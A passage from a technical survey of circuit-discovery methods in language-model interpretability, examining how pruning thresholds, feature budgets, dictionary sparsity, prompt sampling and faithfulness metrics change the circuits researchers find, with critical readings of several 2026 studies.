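| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
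| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. No threshold is an obvious choice. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% multiplies the number of nodes by 2.5 and raises completeness by 0.13. The sweep measures only size and completeness, not whether readers of the 27-node and 236-node graphs would describe the same mechanism.

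Ameisen and colleagues tested the influence ranking that the thresholds use. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature and measured the change in the model's output. Influence predicted this change better than the weight of a feature's direct edge to the output or the size of its activation. For the effect of one feature on another, the rank correlation between influence and ablation was 0.72. These results support ranking nodes by influence, but they don't depend on the percentage the researchers chose for the threshold.

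The diagrams in such studies usually show only part of the pruned graph, chosen without a numerical threshold. Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand and draw the parts of the graph they consider most noteworthy. They deliberately do not measure whether these parts are sufficient for the behaviour, because the diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as one that recognizes a maths problem.

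Thresholds also affect studies that use the shape of the graph as data. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier that uses statistics of the pruned graph for a line of generated code to predict whether the line is correct. One statistic is density, the number of edges divided by the number of possible edges. In Mazur and colleagues' image-target graphs, density falls from about 0.34 before pruning to 0.17 after, as calculated from the median node and edge counts. A classifier can still work if every graph is pruned at the same threshold, but a finding that correct code has denser graphs might not hold at a different threshold. The main experiments in *CodeCircuit* do not vary the threshold.

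### Keeping the edges that every setting keeps

When no threshold has a strong justification, researchers can try several and keep what the resulting graphs have in common. Stability selection, a statistical method for choosing which variables to include in a model, works similarly. It runs a selection procedure on many random subsamples of the data and keeps the variables picked in a large enough share of the runs. A variable picked only because of a few unusual data points will drop out of many of the runs.

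Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, adapted this idea to attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, varying the pruning thresholds instead of the data. Each edge gets an inclusion frequency:

s(e) = settings that keep edge e ÷ all settings tried

The consensus circuit contains the edges with a frequency of 1. Published versions of the paper give different numbers. Unless stated otherwise, the numbers below come from the preprint that reports a consensus circuit about 40 times smaller than the union of the circuits from all settings.

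Parekh compares circuits by influence retained, the influence that still reaches the output through a circuit's edges divided by the influence in the full graph. The main example has three settings on one prompt:

| Graph | Edges | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of node influence, 95% of edge influence | 625 | 0.78 |
| 80% and 98% | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| 90% and 99% | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Edges in all three (consensus) | 625 | 0.78 |
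| Edges in at least one (union) | 25,478 | 0.93 |

The three graphs are nested, so their consensus, the set of edges they all share, is the graph from the strictest setting. Without that setting, the consensus grows to the middle graph, which has 6,917 edges. Leaving out either of the other settings doesn't change it.

Several of the paper's results follow automatically from this. The 40-fold reduction is the ratio of the largest graph's size to the smallest's. Parekh checks that the consensus retains at least as much influence as the worst single setting, which it must if it is one of the settings. The overlaps between the three graphs, which range from 0.025 to 0.27 and average 0.13, are exactly what the formula J = k ÷ k′ gives for nested graphs of these sizes, so they are not evidence of strong disagreement. An edge's frequency of 1, 2/3 or 1/3 depends only on the strictest setting that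 kept it.

Parekh also compared the consensus with the 625 most influential edges of the union. The consensus retained 0.78 of the influence, and the union's top edges retained 0.73. Because the consensus is the strictest graph, this compares two ways of pruning to 625 edges, choosing nodes first or choosing edges directly. It does not show that agreement between settings improves a circuit.

A more informative version combines each of five node thresholds, from 60% to 95%, with each of five edge thresholds, from 95% to 99%. The 25 resulting graphs need not be nested, because the edge threshold is a share of the total edge score, which depends on which nodes remain. Suppose a graph has edges with scores of 0.50, 0.40, 0.06 and 0.04. A 95% edge threshold keeps the first three, which add up to 0.96. If a looser node threshold brings in three more edges of 0.35 each, the total rises to 2.05.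 The five largest edges now add up to 1.95, just over 95% of the total, so the 0.06 edge is removed even though the smaller graph kept it.

The crossed settings produced many such losses. The strictest setting kept 625 edges, but only 180 of them survived all 25 settings, with 0.72 of the influence retained. Each of the other 445 must be missing from at least one graph with more nodes, because raising the edge threshold for a fixed set of nodes can only add edges.

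An edge's inclusion frequency depends on the chosen family of settings. An edge that survives exactly when the node threshold is at least 80% has a frequency of 1/3 among thresholds of 60%, 70% and 80%, but 1 among thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95%. The consensus also depends on the family, and a different set of three settings gave 887 edges instead of 625. In stability selection, statisticians can use the random subsamples to set a cutoff that limits false selections. Parekh's settings are a fixed list, and the method does not use that formal control.

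Parekh tested the consensus on the model itself, using 20 prompts, by setting a random half of the residual stream vectors to zero and then restoring the original values at the layers and token positions of the consensus nodes. This raised the correct token's logit by an average of 19.4. Restoring the same number of random positions raised it by 6.8, and restoring positions outside the consensus from a similar mix of layers raised it by 1.6. The consensus did better than random positions on 18 of the 20 prompts.

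The result depends on the type of corruption. When Parekh replaced the vectors with values from another prompt instead of zeros, the averages were 7.3 for the consensus positions and 3.5 for random ones, and the consensus positions scored higher on only 12 of the 20 prompts. When Parekh ablated the positions instead of restoring them, the logit fell by 22.2 for the consensus positions and 20.1 for random ones. These tests also act on whole residual stream vectors, each carrying many features, so they do not test individual edges. They give some evidence that highly influential nodes lie at important positions, but a single strict setting could also find those nodes.

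A single setting can also retain more influence than the consensus. In the main example, the middle setting retained 0.88 of the influence and the consensus retained 0.78, but the middle setting's graph had 11 times as many edges. Parekh recommends the consensus as a default when the right threshold is uncertain, and accepts that it may retain less influence than a well-chosen single graph.

The abstract for the ICML 2026 version of *CIRCUS* gives different figures. It reports that the consensus is 28 times smaller than the union, retains 86% of the full graph's influence, and has an advantage on 94% of prompts for Gemma and 95% for Llama. It also describes a proof that circuits retaining less influence are less faithful. The preprint makes a more limited claim, using retained influence only to compare circuits within the method and relying on patching for causal evidence.

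### Fixing the number of features

Researchers can set a feature budget instead of a percentage. This fixes the graph's size and lets the share of influence vary. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) tested budgets of 50 to 800 features per prompt on the IOI and docstring tasks, counting a feature separately at each token position where it is active. They used transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, which averaged 4,188 and 5,190 active features per prompt, respectively.

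They ranked the features in five ways. One used a gradient estimate of each feature's effect, much like EAP, and another adjusted this ranking near the cutoff, promoting features that had a larger effect together with features already selected. The third replaced gradients with relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through the network by a different rule. The last two ranked features by the size of their activation or by the effect of ablating each one alone. The table gives the KL divergence from the full model for Llama on IOI, where lower is better:

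| Ranking | 50 features | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Gradient estimate, adjusted for pairs | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Relevance propagation | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Activation size | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| Ablating one at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.13 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of ranking matters at 200 features or fewer, and that gradient and patching methods converge from 400. This conclusion applies to the first three rankings, which are already within 0.02 of each other at 200 features on both models and both tasks. The other two fall further behind as the budget grows. Ablating one feature at a time does well at 50 features but hardly improves after that, because on Llama only about 255 features per prompt had any measurable effect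 when ablated alone. The rest all score zero, so their order is effectively random. Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy among the features, the same problem that backup heads cause in circuits of larger components.

Circuits perform worst when they are small enough for a person to read every feature. On IOI, the Llama circuits chosen by the gradient ranking recovered 27% of the logit difference at 50 features, 43% at 200 and 76% at 800. Two rankings can also score similarly on one measure of performance and differently on another. At 50 features, relevance propagation had nearly the same KL divergence as the gradient ranking but recovered only 15% of the logit difference.

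The study did not measure whether the two rankings select the same features, and similar scores do not show that they do. A smaller budget can also change the explanation. In a prompt that begins "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument", one feature responds to the "and" that joins the two names. The gradient rankings keep this feature when the budget is 100 features but drop it when the budget is 50. The smaller circuit therefore omits the step in which the model represents the names as a pair, and an analyst who saw only that circuit would have no reason to look for it.

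### The sparsity of the dictionary

All these thresholds are applied to a graph that already depends on the sparsity penalty used to train the transcoder. The transcoder learns its set of features, often called its dictionary, by minimizing the error in predicting the MLP outputs plus λ times a penalty on active features. As in O'Neill and Bui's autoencoders, this λ does not act on edges. A larger λ tends to leave fewer features active on each prompt and more of the MLP output unexplained, so the graph starts with fewer feature nodes and larger error nodes.

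Pruning can only remove nodes from this graph. If a strict sparsity penalty has led the transcoder to merge two features or leave one out, no pruning threshold will reveal it. An edge could also survive every threshold in a sweep but be absent from a graph built with another dictionary. Parekh names both the choice of dictionary and the thresholds as sources of uncertainty, but varies only the thresholds and leaves the comparison of several transcoders to future work.

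Ameisen and colleagues chose their sparsity much as they chose their pruning thresholds. Based on early trials of what produced interpretable graphs, they aimed for an average of at most a few hundred active features per token. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 235 active features per token and had a prediction error of 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer model, the figures were 88 and 11.5%. For Haiku, they also raised the sparsity penalty as they added features, because otherwise the number of active features grew.

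A comparison of two types of dictionary shows how much the graph can change before any pruning. In a per-layer transcoder, the simpler type, each feature contributes only to the MLP output of its own layer. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it could hide steps that the model takes. An analyst would also reach different conclusions from the two graphs about which layers process the word "Copenhagen".

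The number of features in the dictionary can also affect what pruning removes. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. The features became more specific as the dictionary grew. A larger dictionary can therefore split one node into several, each with a smaller share of the influence. If these shares fall below the cutoff, pruning may remove a concept that would have stayed in the graph with a smaller dictionary.

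These comparisons vary the design and size of the dictionary, so they do not isolate the effect of λ. In their image model, Mazur and colleagues trained the image-stream transcoders with a penalty of 0.0003, six times the 0.00005 they used for the text stream. Error nodes accounted for an average of 30% of the target's value in the image-target graphs and 3.5% in the text-target ones. The heavier penalty may be one reason the image-target graphs had fewer nodes after pruning, along with the concentration of influence that they describe. The same λ can have different effects in the two streams because their activations differ in scale, so testing this would require retraining the transcoders at several penalties and pruning the new graphs at the same 80% and 98% thresholds.

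## Studies that vary many analysis choices at once

Most of the sweeps so far changed one setting and held the others fixed. To judge whether a threshold changes a circuit a lot, researchers need to know how much circuits change for other reasons. If a new sample of prompts replaces half of a circuit's edges, a threshold that replaces a third of them has a fairly small effect. Several studies from 2026 measured this background variation. One combined seven analysis choices in thousands of ways and counted how often the written conclusion changed.

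### Variation from prompt to prompt

Méloux and colleagues used the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) to measure how much single-edge scores vary. In GPT-2 small, it was often close to 0.5 with exact ablation but above 1 with EAP. An edge with an average EAP score of 0.010 would have a standard deviation of more than 0.010, so its score would be close to zero or negative on many prompts.

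Averaging over prompts removes much of this noise, because the standard error of an average over n prompts is the standard deviation divided by √n. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean for exact ablation, which has a coefficient of variation of 0.5, and 10% for EAP, which has a coefficient of 1. Suppose the cutoff is 10% below an edge's true average. That gap is two standard errors with exact ablation, so about 2% of samples would wrongly drop the edge. With EAP it is only one standard error, and about 16% would. Either method would almost always keep an edge that scores three times the cutoff. How much a circuit changes from sample to sample therefore depends on how many edges score close to the cutoff.

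### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on three kinds of new data to measure the effect on whole circuits. For the bootstrap, they made 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random with replacement from the original set, so each dataset repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals. They also generated new datasets of the same kind as the original, and they paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits. The last two columns give the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

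| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Overlap, paraphrases | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
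| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The bootstrap average of 0.561 is about the same as the value for masks learned with only the random seed changed. It is well below 0.8, the minimum Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable.

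They conclude from the higher overlaps in the next two columns that circuits are more robust to changes in the kind of prompt than to sampling noise, but the comparison does not clearly support this. A bootstrap sample is meant to imitate a new sample of the same size, so the first two columns should be similar. They differ a great deal, and so do the errors. On IOI, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits' predictions differed from the model's on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs but on only 15% with new datasets. The original data and the new datasets probably differ in some other way, such as size, which would affect the overlap too.

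Several of the circuits also reproduce the model's answers poorly. On subject–verb agreement, the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the model on at least 74% of prompts, so their overlap mostly measures how consistently the method finds a failing circuit. The perfect overlap for GPT-2 small on the same task comes from a circuit with a single edge. IOI in GPT-2 small is the most useful case because those circuits give the same answer as the model on 89% of prompts in the bootstrap runs. Their overlap of 0.67 means two circuits of equal size share about 80% of their edges.

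### Changing the settings of small circuits

Méloux and colleagues then kept the data fixed and tried seven scoring methods, each a different combination of estimator, averaging rule and ablation. They compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. The next table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The numbers of shared edges follow from the circuit sizes and the overlaps.

| Estimator, averaging, ablation | Greater-Than: edges | Shared | Overlap | IOI: edges | Shared | Overlap |
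|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, corrupted prompts | 23 | 15 | 0.42 | 3 | 2 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG with blended activations, sum, corrupted prompts | 17 | 4 | 0.10 | 12 | 2 | 0.13 |
| EAP-IG with blended inputs, median, corrupted prompts | 10 | 3 | 0.09 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG with blended inputs, sum, mean ablation | 28 | 28 | 1.00 | 7 | 2 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG with blended inputs, sum, mean at each position | 33 | 14 | 0.30 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
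| EAP-IG with blended inputs, sum, corrupted prompts | 16 | 16 | 0.57 | 7 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Gradients at the two endpoints, sum, corrupted prompts | 16 | 13 | 0.42 | 9 | 1 | 0.07 |

The lowest overlaps, 0.09 and 0.07, come from circuits with so few edges that changing one edge changes the overlap a lot. The 0.07 on IOI is the overlap between a circuit of 9 edges and a circuit of 6 that share one edge. If two circuits of 7 edges differ by one swap, their overlap is 0.75, and with two swaps it is 0.56. Two circuits of 200 edges that differ by two swaps have an overlap of 0.98. The IOI circuits in the table also disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts.

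Some overlaps are low only because the circuits differ in size. On Greater-Than, switching from mean ablation to corrupted prompts gave an overlap of 0.57, although the larger circuit contains all 16 edges of the smaller one. On IOI in the non-instruct Llama, using gradients at the two endpoints produced a circuit with 448 edges, which include all 7 edges of the median circuit. The overlap between these two circuits was 0.016, the lowest for that model.

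The choice of averaging rule changed the circuit found for Greater-Than. The summed version of EAP-IG with corrupted prompts gave the 16-edge circuit, which lies entirely inside the 28-edge median circuit. With the same estimator and ablation, taking the median over prompts gave a 10-edge circuit that shares only three edges with the 28-edge circuit. The 16-edge and 10-edge circuits therefore share at most three edges, an overlap of at most 0.13. In GPT-2 small, the same switch did not change the IOI circuit, and three of the settings returned the same 20 edges.

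When Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings together on one task in GPT-2 small, they got 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, about 1.4%, appeared in any of them. The most common edge was in 92% of the circuits, and the fiftieth most common was in 49%. The circuits were therefore different selections from a small pool of edges. Jaccard overlap counts every edge equally, and they note that a measure weighted by importance might show a stable core with a changing periphery.

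In a separate experiment, they varied the strength of the corruption by adding random noise to the prompts' token vectors at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. Reporting a threshold without the noise strength therefore omits a setting that also changes the circuit.

### A score that varies less

Some of the variation under resampling comes from the estimator, so a better estimator might reduce it. Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), the variant of EAP-IG that they also used on the weight-sparse models. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the edge's signal. CEAP instead multiplies the gradient at each step between the two prompts by the change in the signal during that step, then adds up the results:

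CEAP score = Σ (gradient at step k) × (change in the signal during step k)

The two agree if the signal changes at a constant rate. In a neural network it usually doesn't, and EAP-IG can then give too much weight to a gradient from a step in which the signal barely changed. Wu and colleagues construct an example with two edges whose effects on the output add up. Over three steps, the first edge's signal rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, and the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. The second edge's signal rises by 1 at every step, and its gradient is always 1/3.

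| | True effect | EAP-IG score | CEAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edge | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| Second edge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first edge's signal rose mostly while the output was not responding to it. EAP-IG still multiplies the whole rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3, so it ranks the first edge higher. A one-edge circuit would then keep the wrong edge. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when their effects add up in this way, and that EAP-IG does not always do so.

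The study tested CEAP and EAP-IG on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement. For each task, it drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the four circuits each method found, at a range of sizes. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful, so CEAP did not become more consistent by picking irrelevant edges.

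The proof covers only additive effects and not sampling noise, so Wu and colleagues propose the link between the two results as an explanation but do not derive it. The experiment still shows that part of the instability in EAP-IG circuits comes from the score. That part gives no information about the model, and a researcher can reduce it without changing the threshold. *Certified Circuits* (2026) takes another approach, running any existing discovery algorithm on random subsamples of the data to obtain provable guarantees of stability.

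### Circuits for different templates

A better score cannot remove variation that comes from the model itself. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in different templates, and used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each prompt. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. They found that circuits depended on the template for all three tasks in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

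One experiment swapped the circuits for two prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones. This difference fell to 0.07 with the prompt's own circuit and to −0.22 with the first prompt's circuit, so in the swapped case the wrong forms were more likely.

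These results seem to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. One possible reason is that they averaged scores over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts. The circuits also differed greatly in size. The 20 strongest edges may be similar for two templates even if the next several hundred are not.

Circuits also depended on the template in a study that used a different kind of method. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through attention, one prompt at a time and without corrupted prompts. For each head that attends strongly to some token, the program lists the signals that earlier components contributed to that attention. It removes them, largest first, until the attention weight falls below a threshold, and records the removed signals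 as edges. It then repeats the procedure for the heads that sent those signals.

On IOI, the circuits formed clear clusters by prompt format. In GPT-2 small, the clusters depended on the order of the names at the start of the prompt ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"). In Pythia-160M, they depended on smaller changes in wording. Franco and colleagues also compared IOI prompts in four languages. The circuits used many of the same components in each language, but the signals between them were often specific to one language, so counting only components would have shown more agreement than counting signals.

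Researchers usually average edge scores over a mixture of templates before applying a cutoff, so changing the proportions of the mixture can change the circuit even when the model and cutoff stay the same. Suppose an edge scores 0.018 on one template and 0 on another, and the cutoff is 0.010. If 60% of the prompts use the first template, the average is 0.0108 and the edge is kept, but if only half do, the average falls to 0.009 and the edge is removed.

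In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested how such mixtures affect circuits. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges. The two tasks were addition and entity binding, where the model has to recall which object is in which box.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
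|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on a mixture of addition and entity binding performed well on both tasks, although the single-task circuits did not transfer. Of the mixture circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. The mixture circuit was mostly a combination of the other two, which its faithfulness scores would not have shown.

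Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as versions with active or passive sentences, or with two or three people, and found a circuit for each variant. For 136 pairs of variants across three models, they tested whether each circuit also worked on the other variant's prompts. They counted a failure only if faithfulness dropped by more than the noise in the test.

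| Outcome | Pairs of variants | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transferred | 43 | 0.54 |
| One of the two transferred | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transferred | 7 | 0.45 |

The overlaps are nearly the same, so a researcher could not have predicted from them which circuits would transfer. Transfer also weakened gradually in some cases. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Circuits for neighbouring positions had overlaps of 0.60 to 0.76, and the circuits for the first and eighth positions had an overlap of 0.41. On sequence completion, all nine pairs transferred in both directions, so not every change of wording matters.

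### A multiverse of 15,840 specifications

These experiments mostly changed one or two choices at a time. In a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, researchers run every defensible combination of choices and report how the conclusions vary. In August 2026, Mahale published one for circuit discovery, on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. It varied seven choices, including the metric, the ablation, the threshold and the random seed, for a total of 15,840 combinations. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale publicly registered the design before running the analysis.

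The fixed rule described earlier, which Mahale calls a claim map, then converted each circuit into a statement of its size class and main band of layers. The statements follow the format of Annex IV of the AI Act, which covers technical documentation. Because the rule is deterministic, identical circuits always produce the same statement, so differences in wording cannot come from the writer.

Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a claim. The main result is the flip rate, the share of pairs of specifications whose claims differ. If n_c specifications out of N give claim c, the flip rate is approximately

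F = 1 − Σ (n_c ÷ N)²

F would be 0 if all the specifications led to the same claim, and 0.5 if they were split evenly between two claims. The measured value was 0.732, about what an even split among three or four claims would produce. The most common claim came from 41.1% of the specifications.

Mahale then calculated the flip rate among specifications that had one thing in common:

| Pairs compared | Flip rate |
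|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.73 |
| Same threshold | 0.71 |
| Same metric | 0.59 |
| Same circuit size | 0.27 |

Standardising the threshold lowers the flip rate by only 0.025. Standardising the metric lowers it by 0.138, the most of any of the seven axes, but most pairs still disagree. Circuit size is not one of the axes, but it has a much larger effect than any of them. When size is held fixed and also removed from the written claim, the flip rate is still 0.27, so the remaining disagreement is about layers.

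### Why size mattered more than the threshold

The threshold rule set each circuit's size to one of ten values between 10 and 10,000 edges. The size also depended on the metric, the ablation and the scoring method, as it did for Conmy and colleagues' docstring circuits. Suppose two analysts both want the smallest circuit that recovers 80% of the model's performance, but 10 edges are enough on one analyst's metric and the other's requires 10,000. They would report the same threshold but disagree about whether the circuit is small.

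Standardising the threshold leaves these differences in place. Standardising the metric removes some of them, which may be why it helps more. The distribution of sizes shows how large the effect was:

| Circuit size (edges) | Specifications | Flip rate within this size | Different claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | about 0.4 | |
| 20 | 489 | 0.34 | 4 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 3 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 3 |
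| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 4 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 1 |

The flip rate for 10 edges is an estimate derived from the pooled figure of 0.27. The sizes cluster at the two extremes, with 33% of the specifications at 10 edges and 27% at 10,000. These counts imply that about 79% of all pairs contain circuits of different sizes, and 18% contain a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge one. Pairs in the 18% group must disagree because the claim includes a size class. About 85% of all pairs with different sizes gave different claims.

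The pooled flip rate of 0.27 makes agreement at a fixed size look better than it usually is. The circuits of 10,000 edges all led to the same claim, and they are numerous enough to lower the average. Between 20 and 2,000 edges, where most published circuits fall, the flip rate averages about 0.47. Two analysts who both reported 200-edge circuits would disagree about the layers roughly half the time.

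The agreement among the largest circuits may also have little to do with IOI. In GPT-2 small, 57% of the graph's edges enter the last four of the 12 layers, because later heads can read from more components. If the claim map counts edges by the layer they enter, even a random set of 10,000 edges would lie mostly in the late layers, so analysts could agree on that claim without having learned anything about the task.

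Holding size fixed in this way is also different from requiring every specification to return the same size. Specifications that ended up with 200 edges may be alike in other ways, such as sharing a metric. If every specification had to return 200 edges, the group would be more varied, and the flip rate could be higher than the table's 0.51. Size accounts for much of the disagreement in Mahale's data, but we can't tell from those data how much disagreement a rule about size would remove.

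Circuit size also limits how much two circuits can overlap. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit cannot have a Jaccard overlap above 0.1%, even if one contains the other. Given the sizes in the table, the formula J = k ÷ k′ puts this limit at 4% or less for about 47% of all pairs. Mahale reports a median overlap of 4% and describes the circuits as nearly disjoint. That median is close to what the sizes alone would produce if every smaller circuit were nested in every larger one, so it is only weak evidence that the circuits were not nested. They probably were not, since Mahale also found that they tended to get different examples right.

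### Limits of the multiverse

More than half of the specifications (52.3%) produced no claim, and the share varied by metric. Mahale had fixed the rules for discarding in advance and did not repair any failures. One of the software library's seven discovery objectives did not run on IOI, even though IOI is the library's standard example. The surviving specifications therefore over-represent some metrics, which could raise or lower the flip rate. But the missing cases cannot explain all of the disagreement, because the flip rate would still have been about 0.46 if all 8,279 discarded specifications had given the most common claim.

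The 10-edge circuits are a more serious problem for interpreting the result. Average accuracy rose with circuit size, from 51% to 95%, and 51% is close to chance if the test is only whether the circuit scores the right name above the wrong one. A careful analyst would probably reject such an inaccurate circuit and make no claim based on it. A third of the specifications produced circuits of this size, so the flip rate of 0.73 partly measures disagreement with claims that few people would make. This objection applies less to the rates for 1,000 and 2,000 edges, which were 0.51 and 0.57.

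The flip rate also weights every specification equally. In practice, analysts tend to choose the same few popular methods and default settings, so two analysts could agree more often than two randomly chosen specifications. This agreement would come from habit and would not make the claim more accurate.

Mahale considers the measured flip rate a lower bound because the library omits some defensible choices, such as optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced. But adding choices would not necessarily raise the rate, which would fall if most of the new specifications led to the most common claim.

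The study covers only one model and one task. A larger model has more layers and components, so claims could differ more, but Mahale does not predict whether the flip rate would rise or fall. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M, a model from a different family that can also do IOI, with a grid of 924 cells and three random seeds instead of five. The criteria for a replication or a refutation were set in advance. The August paper reports no results from this replication, and a planned second task has not yet been run.

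## Whether a faithfulness score can choose the cutoff

One way to avoid picking a threshold by hand is to try many circuit sizes and keep the smallest circuit that is still faithful. Hanna and colleagues tried sizes from 30 to 1,000 edges, or 2,000 if necessary, and looked for circuits that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. Among later papers, *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) also uses 85%, while *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) and *GKnow* (2026) use 80%.

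A minimum faithfulness score applies a cutoff to the whole circuit instead of to each edge. This minimum can determine the circuit's size only if the score depends more on the circuit than on how researchers test it, and if a higher score means a better circuit. Experiments since 2024 cast doubt on both conditions.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher makes in any ablation test of a circuit:

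| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, learned features |
| Component type | nodes, edges, whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | another prompt's value, an average, zero, noise |
| Token positions | all positions, or only those that the circuit specifies |
| Direction | corrupt a clean run, or restore clean signals in a corrupted run |
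| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it |

Two similar-sounding tests of whether a circuit is sufficient can differ in which run they start from and which components they change. The first ablates everything outside the circuit in a clean run, so all information about the clean prompt must pass through the circuit's edges. The second restores the circuit's components in a corrupted run, but the restored signals can then spread through edges outside the circuit.

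Miller and colleagues rescored published circuits using different ablation methods, leaving the circuits unchanged. Wang and colleagues had obtained a score of 87% for the IOI circuit by mean-ablating whole heads at specific token positions. Ablating edges instead, which matches the circuit's description more closely, gave a score close to 150%. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores, and averaging over more reference prompts raised them.

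The faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 ÷ 2.5, or 100%. Averaging the percentages for the two prompts, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages; averaging the percentages gave a substantially higher score for their circuit. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with some in the tens of thousands of percent, so an average near 100% does not mean that the circuit matches the model on most prompts.

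Another case study used a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. With mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy was about 33%, the chance level for three sports. With resample ablation it was 0%, because the replacement signals came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards that answer. The circuit also scored 0% with resample ablation, but did far better with mean ablation. This does not refute the original finding, because the circuit was proposed as the place where the model recalls facts, not as everything the task needs.

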